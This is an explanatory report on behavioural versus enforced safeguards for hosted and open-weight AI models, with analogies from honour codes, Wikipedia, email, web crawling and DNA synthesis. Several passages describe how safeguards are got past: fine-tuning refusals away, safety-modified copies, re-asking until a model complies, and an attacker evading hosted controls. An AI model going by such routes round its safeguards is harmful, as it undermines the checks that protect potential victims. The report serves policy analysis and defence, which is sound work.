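# Behavioural and Enforced Safeguards in Openly Accessible AI

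## What separates a behavioural safeguard from an enforced one?

A safeguard is a measure that makes an AI system harder to use for harm. Behavioural safeguards depend on how the model or its users behave. For example, a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent because its developer trained it to decline, and a company's terms of use restrain those customers who choose to follow them. With an enforced safeguard, someone other than the user applies the protection, and it holds whether or not the user cooperates. For example, a company checks a customer's identity before opening an account, or closes the account after a dangerous request. The difference matters most where an AI system is open to almost anyone, especially where people can download the system and run it themselves, because then there may be nobody to enforce the safeguards.

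### What a developer releases

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma compare a model's source code to the blueprint of a building and its weights to the furniture, which determines how people use the rooms. Anyone who has the weights and a suitable computer has, for practical purposes, the model.

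Training can also continue after the developer has finished. Fine-tuning is further training on a small, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights again and needs far less data and computing power than the original run. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone else who holds the weights can use it too. They might make the model better at reading medical notes, or they might produce a safety-modified model, which is a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. Both are derivatives, meaning models made from another model.

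AI models are released to different degrees. Developers keep the most private models to themselves and open others to a chosen few. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe how their employer, Anthropic, at first gave only trusted cyber defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software by itself. Most commercial models are open to any customer through a chat page or an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. In all these cases the weights stay on the operator's machines, and the model is called a hosted model. Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Meta attaches a list of forbidden uses to its weights and DeepSeek permits almost everything, but both companies have made the files public.

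A model can cross that line quickly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available through its API on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It met that date. For twelve days it could monitor requests, turn customers away or switch the model off, but since then it has been able to do so only on its own service. The company had a commercial motive for releasing the weights. When it launched the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and it stopped taking subscriptions. Publishing the weights lets other organisations' computers handle the demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

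A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes availability, whether the files are public, from accessibility, whether people can use them in practice. By its figures, Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, while a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 could run on a personal computer. But people who lack the hardware can rent it or use an inference provider, a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, for paying customers, and this can be cheap. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attempt a simulated attack on a corporate network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and $1.19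 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### The cooperation test

A safeguard is enforced if it still holds when the user does not cooperate, and behavioural if it does not. A user can fail to cooperate by ignoring a rule, lying, rewording a request until the model complies, or retraining the model. Which of these will work depends on the safeguard and on whose computer the model is running on.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
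|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Behavioural: the user can reword the request but cannot retrain the model | Behavioural: the user can also train the refusals away |
| Acceptable-use policy (the developer's list of forbidden uses) | Behavioural, unless the operator backs it with monitoring and bans | Behavioural: no operator sees a breach |
| Content filter | Enforced: it runs on the operator's machines | Optional: the user decides whether to run it |
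| Account ban | Enforced, as long as a new account is hard to get | Absent: there is no account to close |
| Identity check | Enforced | Possible once, before the download |
| Capability limit (the model lacks the dangerous knowledge) | Holds against the user | Holds until somebody teaches the model what it lacks |

Whether a safeguard is behavioural or enforced can depend on where it runs, and the content filter is the clearest example. It is a separate program, often a small model, that inspects requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. Nobel and colleagues count such filters among the layers that sit on top of a model. On a hosted service, every request passes through that layer, and the user can't opt out. A developer can include the same filter with a downloadable model, but the user then decides whether to run it and can get unfiltered answers by loading the weights alone.

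Refusal training is not an enforced safeguard, even on a hosted service, because a user who finds the right wording may still get the model to comply. Hosting does stop users from altering the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can alter them, and AISI calls refusal training "often easily reversible" for people with that access. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cybersecurity tasks, but the testers got past the refusals without altering the weights, by asking again a few times.

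An operator can enforce a ban only against someone it can recognise, so bans depend on identity checks. If someone can open a new account in a minute with an invented e-mail address, a ban mostly just delays them.

Capability limits are the hardest safeguards to classify as behavioural or enforced. If a developer keeps certain material out of the training data, no prompt can extract what the model never learned, whether the model is downloaded or hosted. In that sense, the protection needs no cooperation. But Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that people who hold the weights can retrain a model to gain the ability its developer deliberately left out. Whether the limit holds then depends on how much data, skill and computing power the retraining takes. It makes more sense to treat capability limits as a third kind of protection, which no operator has to apply but a well-equipped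 user may still undo.

The term "enforced" describes who applies a safeguard, and a badly built enforced safeguard can still fail. People fool filters, for example, and Solaiman and colleagues list stolen and leaked API keys, the passwords that give a program access to a hosted service, among the weaknesses of hosted access.

### One request through three systems

Suppose a person wants working attack code for a flaw in a hospital's remote-login software, and the model in each case can write it.

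The operator of a hosted service with verified accounts can restrict access before a person types anything. It can reject the person's application, or it can use tiered access, which gives different users different capabilities, to reserve advanced cybersecurity functions for people who have shown that they defend networks for a living. When a request arrives, a filter may catch it. If the filter misses it, the model may refuse, and if the model complies, another filter may block the code before it reaches the user. If all of these safeguards fail, the operator still has a record with the person's name. It can close the account, inform the police and the hospital, and adjust its filters to block the same wording in future requests. To return, the attacker has to get a second identity through verification.

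A free hosted service without accounts still has filters and refusals, and its operator can limit the number of requests from one connection. But the operator cannot tell whether today's visitor is the one it blocked yesterday, so an attacker can try fifty wordings and then fifty more from another connection. If the filters keep failing, the operator's only sure remedy is to withdraw the capability from everyone, including network defenders.

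Most chances to stop misuse of a downloaded model come before the download. The developer could have kept the weights private. The model host, the website that stores and distributes the files, could have declined to carry them or asked for identification first, though anyone who has the files can pass them on. After the download, the attacker sends requests directly to a machine that may be their own. If the model refuses, the attacker can reword the request, fine-tune the model or look for a safety-modified copy made by someone else. No operator sees any of this, so nobody can ban the attacker or learn from the attempt.

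If the model is too big for the attacker's own hardware, the attacker has to rely on other companies, which may be able to intervene. A cloud firm that rents out machines could close the attacker's account, although it will not necessarily know what its customer is running. An inference provider can filter, log and ban like any other operator, if it chooses to. "Open-weight" therefore describes what people can do with a model, and many will still use it through a service, under whatever controls that service applies, although attackers have the most reason to avoid those controls.

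### Structured access

Shevlane's remark about retraining is part of a larger argument, which is the main source of the case for keeping control through hosting. AI researchers had been debating "publication norms", meaning which models, code and findings to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane, then at Oxford, thought the debate should not centre on that question. A file of weights is information, which people can copy and inspect, but it is also a tool, which people can use without seeing the file. A developer can therefore let people use the tool in certain ways while keeping the information private, an approach Shevlane named structured access.

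The argument for enforced safeguards is that developers cannot reliably control use by publishing some parts of a system and withholding others, because any release that gives users enough information to do good also gives them enough to do harm. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose creators at Microsoft worried about offensive output and published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the complete system. Developers also cannot take back information when an unforeseen danger appears, or stop recipients from sharing it.

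Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the use controls. An open-weight release gives up this second set, so the use controls then work only if users choose to respect them.

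Shevlane's working example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered through an API since 2020. OpenAI sorted applications into those it considered generally safe, those it disallowed, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. It could also watch for breaches and block offenders. Shevlane also looked at ways to protect a model that runs on the user's own machine. One method makes the weights so sensitive that any change ruins the model's performance, and another makes the model work well only with a secret key. Shevlane still judged controlling the use of local models "an uphill struggle".

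An obvious objection to structured access is that it hands power to a few companies with something to sell. Shevlane concedes the risk but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. Shevlane also argues that a download lets each person use the model but gives them no say in how others use it, so it does not spread power in the way its defenders suppose. The second point seems right to me as far as it goes, but the first is only a hope, because structured access can exist without such bodies setting the rules.

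### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are months behind the best closed models. If they were years behind, controls on the best hosted models would cover most of the danger. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until the next release, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

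Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, knowingly or not, so the shorter estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag.

In cybersecurity, where the worry about misuse is most immediate, AISI found in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Jaeho Lee and Barry for the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that figure: 160 for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model, 165 for Mythos Preview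 from April, and 171 for the best closed models in October. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after that comparison, so the gap may have changed.

With a gap of this size, enforcement on hosted models gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic used its head start to let defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Mythos Preview. Five months after announcing that model, Anthropic's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with the developer of GLM-5.3, but AISI, which has nothing to sell, had also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested. In late October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*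 page listed a result in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 each.

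## When does good conduct hold without enforcement?

Rules that depend on good conduct are far older than AI. Neighbours, traders and villagers have kept order among themselves for generations with little help from courts or police, and lawyers, economists and political scientists have studied how. In its pure form, an informal trust regime relies on reputation, repeated dealings and shared norms to keep order, and no gatekeeper decides who may take part. Few real cases are that pure, because most of the communities researchers describe had and used ways to punish people or shut them out.

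### Ranchers, diamond dealers and fishing villages

In 1982 the legal scholar Robert Ellickson interviewed landowners in Shasta County, California, about stray cattle. In some parts of the county the law made ranchers pay for accidental damage to a neighbour's unfenced land, while elsewhere the neighbour bore the loss. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) found that this legal difference had no effect on how people settled disputes. Almost everyone in both areas thought that owners should be responsible for their animals. In most years nobody in the county sued over straying livestock.

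When a cow strayed, the neighbour usually phoned the owner, who fetched the animal and apologised. The neighbour put up with the eaten grass and expected the same tolerance in return. Neighbours also shared water, fences and a volunteer fire brigade, and they kept a rough mental account across all these dealings. One farmer who lost hay worth $300 to $500 turned down the rancher's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the rancher in his debt.

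If somebody's account stayed out of balance, the neighbours gossiped. If gossip failed, they might herd that person's cattle somewhere inconvenient, threaten to shoot the animals, or shoot them, though that is a crime in California. The neighbours punished people themselves instead of going to court, and Ellickson thought fear of such reprisals was one of the main reasons for order in the county.

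Gossip had no effect on one rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis had lived in the county for only about ten years and did not care what the neighbours thought. They complained to the local cattlemen's association, hoping he would care more about the opinion of other ranchers, but he did not. Because Ellis was not concerned about his reputation, the residents had to resort to the law. One neighbour eventually sued, and Ellis's insurer paid $400. The same neighbour also led a campaign to change the liability rule for the area.

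Diamond dealers in New York also avoided the courts, with far more money at stake. They closed deals with a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche*, and sellers often gave buyers a month or two to pay. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, attributes this to what economists call a reputation bond, the profit from future deals that a dealer would lose by breaking an agreement. The Diamond Dealers Club, with about 2,000 members, existed largely to make this bond effective. It posted each applicant's photograph for ten days so that members could object. Members had to take disputes to the club's own arbitrators, who kept a ruling secret if the loser paid within ten working days. Otherwise, the club posted the ruling beside the dealer's picture and told the world's other diamond exchanges.

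So the diamond dealers' club restricted entry, and its system was informal only in that it operated without the state. The dealers also didn't rely on reputation alone. A broker could tell a seller that the buyer had offered $400 a carat when the real offer was $500, and keep the difference. Because that lie was hard to detect, buyers wrote their offers on a sealed envelope containing the stone and signed across the seal. Dealers usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly because someone might gain more by cheating on one such stone than they would lose by damaging their reputation. The system has decayed despite these precautions. Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reports that trust among the merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

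The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied why some communities manage a shared fishery, forest or irrigation system for generations while others ruin theirs. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight design principles that the lasting ones seemed to have in common. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 77 cases from 91 later studies. They split three of the principles in two, making eleven, and counted a case as fitting a principle if the community succeeded with that principle or failed without it.

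| Principle | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| The resource itself has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| Users' benefits match their contributions | 20 | 2 |
| Users can help to change the rules | 36 | 13 |
| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 50 | 13 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
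| Penalties grow with the offence | 25 | 11 |
| Users can settle conflicts quickly and cheaply | 32 | 10 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| Small organisations sit within larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The row on clear membership matters most for openly accessible technology. Of the 39 communities where it was clear who could use the resource, 31 succeeded, compared with 2 of the 24 where it was unclear. Monitors who answered to the users made a similar difference, with success in 27 of the 28 communities that had them and 2 of the 10 that didn't.

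These are associations, and in some cases the causation may be reversed. One Indian study in the review linked guards to worse forests, apparently because villagers hired guards after the damage had begun. Cox and his co-authors were Ostrom's colleagues at Indiana University, although they tried to limit bias by relying on each study's conclusions rather than their own impressions. Some scholars objected to the principle about penalties, arguing that communities with strong social ties don't need sanctions. One described a district in Zimbabwe where people would rather spend time negotiating than punishing. That may well be right for villages whose members share churches, savings clubs and farm work, but the argument has little application to a crowd of strangers.

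### When a breach pays

Game theory can model the trade-off the ranchers and the dealers faced. Suppose a person deals with a community in a series of rounds. Keeping to the norm earns R in each round. Breaking it earns a larger amount, T, in that round, but with probability d the community notices and withdraws its cooperation for good, which leaves the person with a smaller amount, P, in every later round. The weight on the future, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next round counts compared with the same gain now. It is low for people who are impatient or likely to leave.

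A breach brings an immediate gain of T − R. Getting caught costs R − P in every later round, and because each round counts for less than the one before, those losses add up to (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ). The person suffers them only with probability d, so good conduct pays if

T − R ≤ d × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ).

If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the gain from a breach and the loss per round are both 2, and the condition simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + d). If the community sees every breach (d = 1), a weight of 0.5 is enough. If it sees one in ten (d = 0.1), the weight must be at least 0.91. If it sees none (d = 0), the weight would have to be 1, so anyone who discounts the future at all does better by breaching.

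These thresholds are easier to picture if δ is the chance of another round. A weight of 0.5 then means the person expects one more round on average, and 0.91 means about ten more. If the community sees only one breach in a hundred, the person must expect a hundred more rounds. The threshold is the same for somebody who plans to cheat in every round until caught.

Bernstein uses a version of this argument from the economist Robert Sugden, which assumes that every breach is seen. Cooperation can last if the chance of another round exceeds what a party loses by being honest divided by what it gains from the other side's honesty. In the example the loss is 2 and the gain is 4, so the threshold is again 0.5. Bernstein's article prints the fraction upside down, which would require a probability above one.

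The formula also accounts for the auctions. If T rises from 5 to 23, a breach gains 20 instead of 2, and the required weight on the future is 0.91 even if the community sees every breach. Making the gain ten times as large raises the required weight as much as making breaches a tenth as likely to be noticed. Punishment matters just as much. If a cheat can come back under a new name and be treated as before, P equals R, the right-hand side is zero, and no weight on the future is high enough.

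Many people keep promises out of conscience, even when nobody is looking, and enforcement can damage that habit. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites research in which people who had worked under enforceable contracts became less trusting and trustworthy once the contracts were gone than people who had never had any. Kuwabara's own experiment, a simulated online market, found that reputation systems could strengthen trust instead. Adding enforcement can therefore reduce trust, though the effect seems to depend on the kind of enforcement.

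The formula also omits the harm to the victim. It includes only what the person who breaks the norm stands to gain or lose, so the threshold is the same whether the breach spoils a hayfield or kills a thousand people. If 999 people in a thousand pass the test, the ranchers can tolerate the one who fails, but the same rate is not reassuring when one failure is a catastrophe.

### Honour codes

American universities with traditional honour codes have long trusted students who could gain by cheating. Students promise not to cheat and to report those who do, and in return the university does not supervise exams.

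In a study published in 1993, Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges, about half of which had honour codes, to find out whether the codes reduced cheating. Students at the colleges with codes reported less cheating, as in a survey William Bowers published in 1964. McCabe and Treviño found the same when they repeated the study five years later. McCabe later surveyed more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses and found that cheating on tests was up to 50% lower at colleges with codes, and cheating on written work was a quarter to a third lower.

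All these figures depend on what students were willing to admit. McCabe said students who took a survey over the internet doubted its anonymity (The Observer, *Research examines cheating*, 2005). Students who have signed a pledge may be even less willing to admit cheating, because they would also be admitting that they broke a promise. Some of the gap between colleges with and without codes could therefore come from differences in candour. Nobody assigned codes to colleges at random, so the colleges with codes may also attract different students.

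McCabe came to think that the code explained less than he had believed, and that a campus's "cheating culture", meaning how common cheating was and how far students accepted it, mattered most. *Cheating in academic institutions*, a review of ten years of research, likewise concluded that students' beliefs about what their peers do have the strongest influence, though codes can help. Duke University had a much newer code than most of the colleges in McCabe's 2005 sample. The Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Academic Integrity in Undergraduate Life at Duke University* (2018) reports that Duke's results had moved closer to those of colleges with older codes over five years, but that its students still saw more cheating. This fits the idea that a written norm takes years to become established.

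From 1893, Princeton's teachers left the room during examinations, and students had a duty to report one another instead of being supervised. On 11 May 2026, after 133 years of this norm, the faculty voted, with one member against, to bring supervisors back. Jarrett and Gordin (2026), in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations*, gave the faculty two main reasons. The first was that AI on small devices had made it easier to cheat and harder for classmates to notice. The second was that students who did notice cheating had become afraid to report it openly, because their peers might shame them on social media or publish their personal details. Many reports were now anonymous, which made them hard to follow up.

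Both reasons concern d, the chance of getting caught. Students could see less cheating and reported less of what they saw, so d fell while the temptation to cheat grew. In a 2025 survey of seniors, 44.6% knew of violations they had not reported, according to daily.dev's *Princeton faculty mandate proctoring for in-person exams, upending 133 years of precedent*. About 30% of seniors admitted to cheating, according to Entrepreneur's *Princeton University Had This Rule for 133 Years*. Neither figure shows whether cheating had grown, and the case for change rested partly on a widespread perception that it had. In September, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) added evidence of a rise in recorded cases, although the number of recorded cases also depends on who reports violations.

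Princeton has tried to make students' conduct in exams visible again without changing the pledge or the punishments. Supervisors watch and can testify, but they do not interfere with the students, and the student-run Honor Committee still judges every case. *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports a survey of 806 students in which 50.1% favoured supervision and 44.9% opposed it.

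Stanford, whose students wrote its honour code in 1921, took longer to allow supervised examinations. In 2023 the undergraduate senate rejected a plan that included a study of supervision, and the faculty responded by voting 21 to 12 to allow it on their own authority, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate moves to allow exam proctoring*. The students then accepted the study. A trial began in a few courses in spring 2024 and grew to 19 that autumn. By May 2026 the faculty and both student bodies had voted to allow supervision in all classes, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026). The rule took effect on 1 September and does not require instructors to supervise.

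### Wikipedia

Vandals have not overrun Wikipedia, even though it lacks most of what kept the ranchers cooperating. Anyone can edit most of its articles without giving a name, and many people edit once and never return, so neither reputation nor the prospect of later dealings does much to restrain them.

The main reason is that damage is easy to see and undo. The software keeps every version of every page, publishes a running list of changes, and lets any reader restore an earlier version in a few clicks. Repair often takes less effort than vandalism. This keeps T low in the formula, because a prank that disappears within a minute gives its author almost no benefit. If T is no higher than R, good conduct is worthwhile whatever weight people place on the future, even if nobody ever punishes the culprit.

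Wikipedia's volunteers have help from ClueBot NG, a program that scores new edits and undoes those that look like vandalism, often within seconds. In the first half of 2011, it stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a stretch. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared those periods with normal ones and found that bad edits stayed up for almost twice as long without the bot. People and other tools eventually undid them, so repairs did not depend on the bot, though it made them faster.

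Administrators can also block an account, or protect a page so that only established users or administrators can edit it. Bots, blocks and page protection are enforced safeguards, and they work because all edits to Wikipedia are made on the Wikimedia Foundation's servers. Anyone may download the text and fill their own copy with nonsense, which no bot will repair, but readers go on using the original. Even on the site itself, reversing an edit restores the article but does not help a reader who has already acted on a false drug dose.

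### Five conditions

Five conditions explain most of the successes and failures above. Four come directly from the literature, but no single source lists all five, and the list as a whole is an inference.

Members must be known, so that the group can tell who belongs and recognise someone who comes back. This is the first of Ostrom's principles, and the Diamond Dealers Club applied it with photographs. Members' conduct must also be visible. Ostrom described this condition in terms of monitoring, and mobile phones removed that visibility at Princeton. Finally, members must expect to deal with each other again, as Ellickson and Bernstein argue and the formula requires.

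The group must also be able to impose penalties that the culprit will mind. Ostrom's principle about graduated penalties covers part of this. In the early 1980s the diamond traders' club expelled a dealer, Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in public but really for publishing a price list that other members disliked. The penalty failed because Rapaport had broken no contracts, so traders had no reason to shun him. He sued, won readmission in a settlement, and later sat on the club's board of arbitrators.

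Only the condition that breaches be small and reversible is inferred. Ellickson, Bernstein and Ostrom do not state it, but their evidence and Wikipedia's suggest it. Shasta County residents absorbed small losses and were more likely to demand money for large ones. Diamond dealers took the biggest stones to auction. Wikipedia can leave its pages open to editing because damage to them can be reversed. The condition matters because reputational penalties come only after a breach, so a community has to survive the breach before it can punish anyone.

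Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. Few Wikipedia members are known, but their conduct is visible and damage is easy to repair. The dealers used a strict admissions process to compensate for high stakes. None of these communities relied on good conduct alone where one breach could do vast and permanent harm. A single breach in DNA synthesis could do such harm. The people who run web crawlers, the programs that copy websites in bulk, can often hide their identities.

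## What happened when voluntary norms met users who ignored them?

Web crawling, email and the sale of synthetic DNA all grew up under voluntary rules. In each case some people ignored the rules, and somebody who could refuse requests has started to do so, sometimes very late.

### Websites and crawlers

In 1994 crawlers overwhelmed a website run by Martijn Koster, who proposed that sites publish a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Search engines adopted the idea, and *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* recounts that it worked as an informal standard for more than 20 years. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, formalized it in 2022 as *RFC 9309*. The document describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and that are "not a form of access authorization".

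A site can use its robots.txt file to tell a specific crawler, such as GPTBot, which gathers text for OpenAI, which pages not to fetch. A compliant crawler reads the file first and skips those pages. The server still sends them to a crawler that doesn't read the file, so robots.txt is a purely behavioural safeguard.

Search engines had good reason to comply, because they needed access to sites, and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. AI has weakened that exchange. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a new protocol for consent and payment, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI-written summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Pew did not claim that the summaries caused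 the difference, and summaries may appear mostly for questions that need only a short answer. Whatever the cause, a site owner who sees fewer visitors has less reason to welcome crawlers.

Many website owners began using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. In April 2023 hardly any sites did this. A year later, such restrictions covered more than 5% of the text in large collections used for training, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

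Establishing how many crawlers obey robots.txt is harder. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested how bots responded to three versions of the file on live websites. The first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second limited them to a few pages, and the third barred most of them entirely. Bots complied less when the rules were stricter. Scores for AI search crawlers ranged from 0.895 down to 0.348, where 1 means full compliance. A bot that visits only once an hour obeys the 30-second rule even if it never reads the file, so the researchers also compared each bot's behaviour under the test versions with its behaviour under the sites' ordinary file.

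Other studies have been more favourable to the big companies. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises one that found major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt, and another that found moderate compliance, with some of the breaches due to spoofing, where one bot gives another's name. These results can all be true if the large, named crawlers mostly comply and others don't. However, they all rely on the name a bot sends, which its operator can choose freely. A rogue crawler that calls itself GPTBot makes OpenAI look worse than it is, while one that poses as an ordinary web browser may not be counted as an AI crawler.

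In August 2025 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of the second kind of disguise. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all crawlers, then asked Perplexity's service about them and received detailed answers. Perplexity disputed the accusation, and Cloudflare has a commercial interest because it sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, the test did not rely on the name a crawler gave itself, because it looked for the websites' content in Perplexity's answers.

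Cloudflare was already blocking crawlers by then. Cloudflare hosts about 20% of the web, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Requests for those sites reach its servers first, so it can refuse them. Until July 2025, AI crawlers could enter unless the site's owner objected. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that it would block them by default unless they paid. Owners can also have Cloudflare enforce their robots.txt file, which crawlers could otherwise ignore. Payment has moved more slowly than blocking, and in August 2026 Cloudflare still listed its "pay per crawl" scheme as a closed trial.

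Sites outside such networks use other methods. Anubis, a free program that several open-source software projects adopted in 2025, makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page. A single reader barely notices the puzzle, but a crawler requesting millions of pages has to do a lot of computing.

Defences against crawlers also burden people who did nothing wrong. Puzzles slow down readers with old phones, and a general block on bots can keep out archivists and researchers. *terms.txt* reports that Cloudflare describes small sites as having to choose between allowing AI training and becoming harder to find. Site owners disagree about which is worse. GPTBot is the AI crawler they most often forbid by name and also the one they most often explicitly allow. Blocking also does nothing about text that companies have already collected.

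### Email

Email began with even more trust. Under the 1982 protocol, a mail server accepted messages from any machine that connected, without checking the sender's address it gave. Many servers also passed on mail for strangers. This was reasonable while most users worked at universities and research laboratories, where an administrator could complain to a colleague about anyone who misbehaved.

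A salesman had tested the norm as early as 1978, when he sent an advertisement for computers to several hundred people on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. He got a reprimand, and few people copied him for years. The reprimand mattered because he belonged to a small network and wanted to stay on it. Once the internet opened to commerce in the 1990s, advertisers and swindlers could send mail from anywhere, under any name, to people they would never deal with again.

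By the late 2000s, most industry estimates put spam at more than four-fifths of all email. Those estimates came largely from companies that sold filters, but a more careful study explains why spam was so common. In 2008, Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers that sent spam and redirected some of its advertisements to a harmless imitation of the online pharmacy they promoted. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases. Few businesses could survive on that response, but sending another million messages cost the spammers next to nothing. The hijacked computers also hid the spammers' identities, so they could break the norm for a tiny gain with almost no risk of punishment.

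Mail providers responded in stages. In the late 1990s, administrators began sharing lists of machines known to send spam so that servers could refuse their connections. Filters that classified messages by their words came next. Neither method could verify that a message bearing a bank's address came from the bank, so providers needed sender authentication, which has three main standards. With SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of the address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiving server checks using a key published by the domain. With DMARC, the receiving server checks that the domain in the sender address shown to the reader matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and the domain's owner can ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

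For years these standards were voluntary too. Senders gained little by adopting them while receivers still accepted unauthenticated mail, and receivers could not refuse that mail without losing many legitimate messages. Two large providers, Google and Yahoo, changed this in February 2024 when they began requiring authentication from bulk senders. For Gmail, a bulk sender is anyone who sends its users about 5,000 or more messages a day.

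A spammer can still pass authentication by registering a domain and signing every message correctly, but the domain then acquires a record, and the provider can refuse its mail next time. The United States had banned false sender information in bulk commercial email in 2003, but prosecutors had to find the sender before they could act, whereas a mail provider can refuse a message without ever knowing who sent it.

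Email has lost some of its openness as a result. Filters discard some messages that people wanted. In 2014 Yahoo asked receivers to reject any mail with a Yahoo sender address that failed the checks. This disrupted mailing lists across the internet, because a list resends its members' messages from its own server. Anyone can still run a mail server, but they may struggle to reach people who get their mail through Google or Microsoft.

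### Synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a manufacturer, which makes the molecule and posts it. In 2002 scientists in New York State showed they could build a working poliovirus this way without starting from a live virus. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how the industry reacted. A few companies began to compare orders with the genomes of dangerous organisms, but many did not. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* invented a company and had a very short piece of the smallpox genome delivered to a house in London.

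The manufacturers then argued about how much screening they could afford. Having human experts examine every suspicious match was expensive, and the price of DNA was falling. In 2009 two of the largest firms proposed a cheaper check that left the experts out. Critics objected that it would miss too much, and the firms withdrew it within months. That November five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Under its protocol, members compare every order with databases of regulated pathogens, have a person review possible matches, check who the customer is, report orders they refuse, and keep records for eight years. The American government published similar guidance, also voluntary, in 2010. A review in 2015 found that most firms followed it.

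Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested DNA suppliers' voluntary safeguards with FBI approval. His team used a false name and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory work when it ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Esvelt told a Senate committee that 36 of them sent DNA, together enough to make the virus three times over (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). None of the suppliers broke the law, because American rules covered the complete genome but not its pieces.

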